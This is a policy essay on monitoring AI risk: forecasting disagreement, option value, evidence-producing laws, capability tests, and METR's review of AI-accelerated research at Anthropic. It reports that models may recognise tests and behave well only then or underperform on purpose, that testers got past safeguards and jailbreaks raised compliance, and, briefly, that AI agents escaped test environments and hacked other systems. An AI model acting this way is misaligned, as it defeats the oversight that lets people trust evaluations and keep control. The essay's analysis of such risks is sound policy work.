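Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for questions that would bring opposing camps closer. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, worked with 11 people worried about AI. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem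 to explain the gap.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 signals. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. In a typical pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, the two estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would close about 5% of that gap on average, or roughly one point.

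Most of that point would come from METR finding nothing, which would lower the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 22.8%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A few worried participants said a positive finding would reassure them somewhat, because it would mean that evaluators were doing their job. A government that waits for METR's findings should therefore decide beforehand how it would interpret them.

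These scores measure changes in belief, not how useful a finding is to someone making a decision. For precautions that are worthwhile above 7.5%, the METR finding would be useless to the median person in either group, since the sceptic would stay well below that level and the worried participant well above it. The finding could matter for the cheap precaution in the previous section, which was worthwhile above about 0.33%, because the sceptic would reject it at 0.1% and accept it at 1%. One of the sceptics wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, so for that person a more precise estimate within this range wouldn't be worth getting.

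The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk if American growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the American government required tests before AI systems were deployed. These are among the easiest signals for governments to collect. Growth figures can still be valuable for tax and labour policy, but they aren't a substitute for monitoring dangerous capabilities.

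The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of their disagreement is about speed, so it is perhaps surprising that most questions about AI's near-term abilities changed their views so little. They may have thought seven years was too short to learn much about 2100.

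Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each signal separately, but several small signals together could be worth more than any one of them. Checking this would take many forecasts, because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers and ten have 1,024. Alexander points out that nobody would ask people to forecast that many cases, but an AI forecaster could do it for a little more money. Its answers would be useful only if it were good at conditional questions, and researchers haven't yet shown that AI forecasters are.

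*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for better forecasting, argues that even modest gains in knowledge over the next one to five years would save a massive number of lives in expectation. This could be right, because a tiny improvement in a decision about everyone's survival is worth a lot. But the new knowledge has to improve a decision, and changing a forecast from 20% to 19% usually won't.

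### Choices that nobody can undo

Waiting for a signal is more valuable when one of the options is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam later, but it can't restore the valley once a reservoir has covered it. If people may learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a government that cares only about expected value. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

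Releasing an AI model for anyone to download is irreversible, because its developer can't take the copies back. Suppose that releasing a model would benefit society by 100 units if it is harmless, which has a 70% chance, and harm society by 150 units if it greatly helps criminals. Releasing it now is worth 70 − 45 = 25 units on average. Suppose also that waiting a year loses 10 units but lets the government learn which kind of model it is. The government can then allow the release only if the model is harmless, which is worth 70 units on average, or 60 after subtracting the loss from waiting. If the government learns nothing during the year, waiting reduces the average value from 25 to 15.

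Option value doesn't always favour caution, though. A ban can also be hard to undo if researchers leave the field or companies move abroad, and lifting it wouldn't help people who had already died without a treatment that AI would have found.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, a technology such as generative AI could speed up growth in many sectors but may also do harm, and society learns about the risks over time. The best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. As Jones notes, the case for delay depends on the harm being irreversible. If society could drop the technology without loss as soon as it proved harmful, there would be much less reason to delay.

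In this model, faster technological improvement makes slower adoption optimal when the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology offers larger gains, but an economy that already depends on it also has more to lose if it proves dangerous, so learning about the danger before adopting it becomes more valuable. Companies that don't bear all the harm themselves won't take enough account of this and will adopt the technology at the wrong pace.

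The passing of time can provide information about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of causing a visible accident each year. After three years without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3%.

But people would learn nothing in those years if no one were using the technology. Gans (2024), replying to Acemoglu and Lensman, argues that when people discover harms mainly through real use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner, especially if people can still reverse course. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the reply in Economic Policy, applies this argument to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in releasing large AI models. It concludes that a pause makes sense if we can learn about the harms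 during it, and otherwise only for people who are already very worried.

Near-term monitoring seems right for harms like fraud or poor medical advice, which happen often and leave time to respond. It is a dangerous way to learn about a harm that nobody could reverse. For those cases, a government would need tests that give useful evidence before wide use, or a release small enough to limit the damage from a failure.

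The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust thrown up from untarred roads.

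The late alarm in the table shows how much this dilemma reduces the monitor's value. If acting after an alarm averts 40% of the loss rather than 80%, the monitor's value to an official at 5% falls from 20.2 to 6.2. It falls to zero for an official at 15%, who should take precautions now. If late action averts less than about 22% of the loss, the monitor is worth nothing even to the official at 5%.

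Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies and decisions that stay easy to correct. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations, for instance, could keep enough trained staff to do the scheduling without it. Such preparation makes monitoring more valuable. In the example, raising the share of the loss that late action averts from 40% to 60% would more than double the monitor's value to the official at 5%, from 6.2 to 13.2.

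### Laws that produce evidence

Some politicians and researchers argue that governments should hold off on AI regulation until they have better evidence of harm. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing a California AI safety bill in 2024. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass laws that would produce evidence.

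Their argument depends on distinguishing what they call substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it makes process rules more useful, because these rules improve our understanding and usually cost much less.

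Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI laws. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. They would also have to document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down, and the law would protect employees who report violations. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found that none fully required independent risk assessments.

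Much of this evidence won't automatically become public, because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an email from a worried engineer can help plaintiffs win a lawsuit. If the law required every developer to document risks, and courts could compare one company's documents with its competitors', keeping quiet would no longer be the safest choice.

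Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, who had headed research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

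The precedents are a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but they are weaker evidence about how to treat the risk of extinction from AI. By 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence, because the American surgeon general had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas evidence about superintelligence is scarce. The precedents are also cases in which the warnings proved right. In 1977, by contrast, American regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. That delay was sensible, partly because Congress used it to learn more about the risk.

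The two sides' positions are also closer than their slogans. Seventeen researchers who called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports that standard for commitments that are hard to reverse. The researchers also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that they gave regulators no particular role in either. So the main disagreement is whether the law should require companies to provide the information.

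Casper and colleagues call the possible downside of registration practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration, but acting on information can also lead to costly mistakes. In the monitoring example, 95 of every 130 alarms are false when the risk is 5%, and each false alarm leads the government to spend 60 on precautions it doesn't need. The monitor is still worth having despite these false alarms.

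### If nobody acts on the alarm

The calculations so far assume that the government will act when the alarm sounds, but it might ask for another study. By then, companies will have had more time to build products that people depend on, and ministers may have promised growth from them. Anyone who wants immediate precautions therefore has good reason to suspect that a proposal to monitor is really a proposal to do nothing.

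In the example, let r be the chance that the government acts after an alarm. To the official at 5%, who would otherwise wait, the monitor is worth 20.2 × r. If it costs 10, it is worth buying as long as the official thinks the government is at least about 50% likely to act.

For the official at 15%, choosing monitoring instead of action would mean giving up precautions that could start today. That choice is worth 72.6r − 60, which is positive only if r is above about 83%. If r is 70%, monitoring would be worse than acting now, even if the monitor were free. Alarmed people can therefore reasonably refuse monitoring as a compromise unless the government is committed to acting on the results. They have no such reason to oppose monitoring that comes *in addition* to precautions.

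### Harm without warning

A more basic objection is that the worst harms may come without warning. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Anyone who counted only disasters would have grown more confident until the accident. Dams, bridges and oil rigs have often failed in the same way after long periods of normal operation.

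Before the Challenger disaster, however, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier shuttle flights, and the night before the launch some of them argued against going ahead in the cold. Managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning safely. Near misses can therefore be much more informative than a count of disasters, as long as people don't take each one as proof that the system can survive it.

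Some dangers may not produce near misses either. Suppose half of the dangers the monitor would have caught strike without warning, so that it catches 35% instead of 70%. Its value to the official at 5% falls from 20.2 to about 7, and it becomes worthless to the official at 15%. Silence from the original monitor would have lowered that second official's estimate to 5.6%, low enough to hold off on precautions. Because silence from the weaker monitor lowers it only to 11.3%, the official should take precautions whatever the monitor shows.

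The objection that monitoring misses most dangers is correct, and it supports early precautions for people who already think the danger is fairly likely. It doesn't show that monitoring is useless for everyone else. An official who puts the probability of danger at 5% and gives up on monitoring for this reason will still take no precautions, and will also miss the dangers that monitoring would have caught.

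### What asteroid surveys bought

Governments have already paid to monitor one possible cause of human extinction. In 1998, at the urging of Congress, NASA set out to find within ten years 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster if they hit Earth. As late as 2009, NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on its near-Earth object programme, and by 2011 astronomers had passed the 90% mark.

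Astronomers have found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid of this size at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Only a twentieth of that danger remains unaccounted for, so his figure for the next century is 1 in 120,000. The survey didn't change any asteroid's path, but it was valuable because governments learned from it that they didn't need to build an expensive defence against the asteroids it had found.

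The early stages of a monitoring programme may well be cheaper than the later ones. Smaller asteroids, for example, are harder to find than large ones. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by then astronomers had found well under half. NASA is now building a space telescope to find them, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

The surveys have also shown how to handle an alarm. In February 2025, astronomers' estimate of the chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. Within days, further observations had reduced it to almost nothing. Nobody had to choose between ignoring the danger and launching a spacecraft, because the possible impact was seven years away and observing the asteroid again cost very little. If governments ever need to act, they have some idea of how, because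 in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

Asteroids are unusually well suited to monitoring. Physicists can calculate their orbits decades ahead, and observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. Once astronomers have found most of the large ones, their catalogue stays useful for a long time. A catalogue of AI models, by contrast, goes out of date with every release, and a clean result for this year's models is much weaker evidence about next year's. Asteroid surveys also have a gap, because a catalogue of nearby asteroids doesn't help with comets from the outer solar system, which may give only months of warning.

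## What monitoring can detect, and how findings lead to action

The harms that people forecast from AI would show up in different places, so no single survey could detect them all. A new ability to help with cyberattacks would appear first in a laboratory test, and lost jobs would appear in payrolls. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would appear mainly in the private records of a few companies. Governments get some of this information within days, but they get some of it only if a company agrees to share it.

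### Testing models for dangerous abilities

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test what AI models can do in areas such as hacking and biology. Their staff give a model tasks of known difficulty and try to get around its safeguards. If the developer gives them early access, they can have results before the model's public release.

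The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but finding them was getting harder. Getting around the safeguards on requests about biological weapons took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

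The American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When evaluators used a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download these models. To evaluate the most advanced closed models, both bodies have mostly depended on voluntary agreements with the developers.

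A test can also miss an ability that the model has. In a list of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Repeated attempts matter a great deal in hacking because an attacker can usually see which one worked. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Even a thorough test measures only what a model can do, so it is of little help in predicting how many criminals will use the model or how well their targets will defend themselves.

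### Counting incidents

Incident records start from harm that has already happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses AI to sort news stories from around the world into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. New cases appear within days. The separate AI Incident Database relies on people to submit and edit reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents there for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

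That increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use fell by 22%. Journalists may also have become more interested in the subject, and many harms never reach them. A fraud victim may not know that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and a company has little reason to publicise a near miss.

Reporting laws can fill part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A record that includes these reports should give a more accurate picture of rare and serious harms than one compiled from the news, at least if companies recognise the incidents and report them honestly.

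### Jobs in payrolls and surveys

The most closely watched social effect of AI is on employment, where two careful studies from 2025 seem to disagree.

Using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The paper came out in August 2025 with data up to July, which is very fast for labour market research.

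Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had barely changed compared with those of non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

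Both results could be right. The Danish study mostly compared people who already had jobs, so it could miss graduates whom nobody hired. It also covered an earlier period, in a country with different labour laws. And a sharp fall among young workers can barely change total employment. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, the occupation shrinks by only about 1%.

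The American result is harder to attribute to AI than it looks, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally. The comparison doesn't rule out that firms short of money stopped hiring junior programmers in particular. A labour ministry can still learn quickly from payroll data that young people in some occupations are in trouble, and could decide to help them before anyone has settled the cause.

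AI companies also publish data on how customers use their products. In its *Economic Index* of September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, in which the customer hands over a whole task. Such data are available almost immediately and may show where to look next in payroll data. But they cover only one company's customers, and a firm that automates a task may keep the person who used to do it.

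### How much of AI research AI is doing

Sarma and colleagues think that how much AI speeds up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability. They also think AI companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs will do far worse.

The companies' own figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what this implies about the speed of research, but some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to build and checking it, and every piece of code needed both. Even if coding then took no time, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise would have to mean that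 AI has also sped up the other half, or that each line of code now gets less thought, and these would have very different effects on progress.

Anthropic also published an estimate in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training data and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

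The main measurement combines scores on many benchmarks into one index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the date assigned to each model matters. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic staff, and included models the company never released, since these may already be in use to build their successors. With these dates and models, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

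| Source of uncertainty | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| Error in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'.

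METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. However, the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

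In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be true even if the pace of progress has only doubled. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a company's computing power triples in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9²). If computing power still only triples, the algorithms must improve 27-fold (3³), so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast.

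Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If output grows with the square root of each, tripling it with no extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. The estimate's agreement with the staff's answer may be a coincidence. METR (2026) warned in May that people answer complex quantitative questions about AI's effect on their work inaccurately, and it treats the poll at Anthropic as very loose evidence.

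Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

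Two facts give that judgement some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. METR also reported results that were awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the public in an August report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, but readers of the public version couldn't have known the figure was so close to two.

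### What the public pays for monitoring

The British institute reports a budget of about £66 million a year, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American centre in 2026, for a combined total of roughly $100 million.

A wrong decision could cost far more than monitoring. If the United States followed Jones's advice to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, and the danger turned out not to exist, it would waste about $310 billion a year. A monitoring budget of $100 million would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 3,100 chance of preventing one year of that waste. Governments may also err by doing too little. If each life is valued at $10 million, the two bodies would justify their budgets by preventing an average of ten deaths a year.

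These comparisons don't prove that doubling the budgets would double the benefit, because a finding is useful only if it might change a decision. Money may not be the main constraint either. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It needed so little staff time because Anthropic opened its records, and no amount of money would have made it possible if the company had refused.

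### Deciding in advance

A government that waits for a finding before discussing how to respond will lose time when time is shortest. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposed that companies and governments agree on the response beforehand. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get it to do so.

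People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can sign the same commitment to act if a specified condition occurs. A sceptic can sign because they expect the condition never to occur and the commitment to require almost nothing of them, while someone who is alarmed gets a promise of action when it is still easy to give. Mengesha and colleagues write that a test then works as a tripwire, so nobody has to forecast the date.

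Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all adopted such thresholds, and at least one has led to action. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. So it released the model with stronger protections, including software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic knew in advance what the protections were, and it could still sell the model.

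Sarma and colleagues also propose triggers for governments. If AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, officials should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away. They add that annual assessments would be too slow if such changes come in the late 2020s.

Both triggers name something observable, but neither is easy to measure. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times the length at which METR considers its task measurements unreliable. For the second trigger, the 26% figure is Anthropic's estimate about itself, and "led by Claude" may not mean the same as "substantially automated". The proposed response is only a reassessment, which is sensible for an initial trigger, provided someone has to carry it out by a given date.

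### The line that Anthropic crossed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that automates research. It is met if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase.

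In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and described this threshold in its filings for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

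Some people thought the announcement came late. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed it by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

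A company that waits for benchmark scores to show faster progress will always act late, because the research that caused the progress will already be over. Counting expected progress can avoid this delay, but it also makes the tripwire a forecast again. Outsiders can't score that forecast because Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

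Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outside experts review. These measures could well catch a problem, but none requires the company to slow down. Two days after the announcement, Zinner could find no separate notice of it on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

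The policy also says that every developer at this point should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile state couldn't steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

An earlier version of the policy committed the company to reduce its risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in a rewrite led by Karnofsky, who had joined the company. The argument was that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises nobody will honour, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

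If Anthropic's reasoning is correct, it applies to every other company in the race. In that case, a threshold that a company sets for itself can produce information and moderately expensive precautions, but it can't be expected to produce a halt. A halt would have to come from someone with authority over all the competitors.

### Thresholds that shift

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic published five versions of its policy. Many of the changes were clarifications, but these can still matter. In April the company explained that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under the assumptions in Cotra's calculation, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic research by a factor of √2 (about 1.4) and overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, so a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it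 doubled the rate of progress.

METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an estimate near 2 could not settle whether Anthropic had passed 2. This limits the threshold's usefulness. It would be better to choose the method beforehand and attach milder measures to a lower threshold. For instance, the company might have to admit outside evaluators if the central estimate reached 1.5, and stronger measures could follow at 2. Anthropic's own policy suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

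*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies tend to resist fixed triggers. These triggers take away managers' discretion and show regulators and rivals what the company would sacrifice. Too many false alarms create pressure to relax the standard. Keeping an indicator up to date also takes steady funding, and without it the indicator becomes an occasional check that gives no warning. In experiments on climate cooperation, groups that would have paid to avoid crossing a known disaster threshold stopped contributing when they weren't sure where the threshold was.

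Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file what they would do in given emergencies, and at what point. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The bond would have to be large, because a company that expected to lose $1 billion by delaying a model would rationally give up a $100 million bond rather than delay.

### Data that the companies hold

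The companies being monitored hold most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated R&D and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of that report relied on non-public evidence, including a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

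Sharing such data can harm the company that does it. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem, since a company that reveals its numbers alone may attract regulation and help its competitors. Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit even for people worried about safety, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse.

That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a government body that can keep secrets. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Officials who read the full evidence could at least say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

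### Models that recognise tests

Capability tests also have a weakness that asteroid surveys don't, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

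A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. In the monitor example, silence lowered an official's estimate from 5% to 1.7%. If half of the dangerous models that the monitor would otherwise have caught recognise the test and pass it, the estimate falls only to 3.7%. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can offer no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

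This weakens tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do, although a model could also fail a capability test on purpose. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or study real use with suitable privacy protections. They can also rely more on measurements that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as how much computing power a company uses or how quickly it produces better models.

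### Powers to act on an alarm

Even a clear warning achieves little if nobody has the authority to respond. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to decide early who would lead the response if a model passed a threshold, and with what powers, money and expertise. They also find that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has passed one.

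The European Union has gone furthest towards creating such powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in Europe, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion.

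These powers may not cover the danger that Anthropic's threshold is about. The AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers AI companies' internal experiments. METR's assessment found that models never released to the public were part of the acceleration. If the lawyers are right, Europe could block the sale of a dangerous model but might have no authority over the company's use of it to build the next one. This may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

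Dario Amodei's proposals for American legislation directly address companies' internal use of their models. Chan and Huamani report that Amodei called in a September essay for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, which Sam Altman also supported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, adds proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

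The 90-day wait is about right for an inspection, since METR's assessment took 77 days. But its value depends on what people learn during it. If the company can refuse requests for data, or if no finding would lead the government to extend the wait, it will mostly postpone the same decision. "Much stronger" would also need a definition that a company couldn't avoid by releasing models in many small steps.

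David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established companies. The charge deserves an answer, because Anthropic can afford compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can, and a waiting period that applies to everyone could help the leading company keep its lead. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies with the most capable models, so that Anthropic would carry much of the burden itself. It would also be wise to have someone other than the leading companies write the tests.

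A second objection is that foreign rivals wouldn't have to wait. If they are only a few months behind, 90 days is a large part of the lead. The company could still earn revenue from its new model during the wait, but its development would slow, which a government worried about China would want to avoid. People who are most afraid of AI complain instead that the plan does too little, because Amodei opposes a general pause and the plan lets development continue after each wait unless the government steps in. Whether it would step in depends on the standard of evidence for calling a training run too risky. Parliaments could set that standard before the first case arises, when no particular company's product is at stake.
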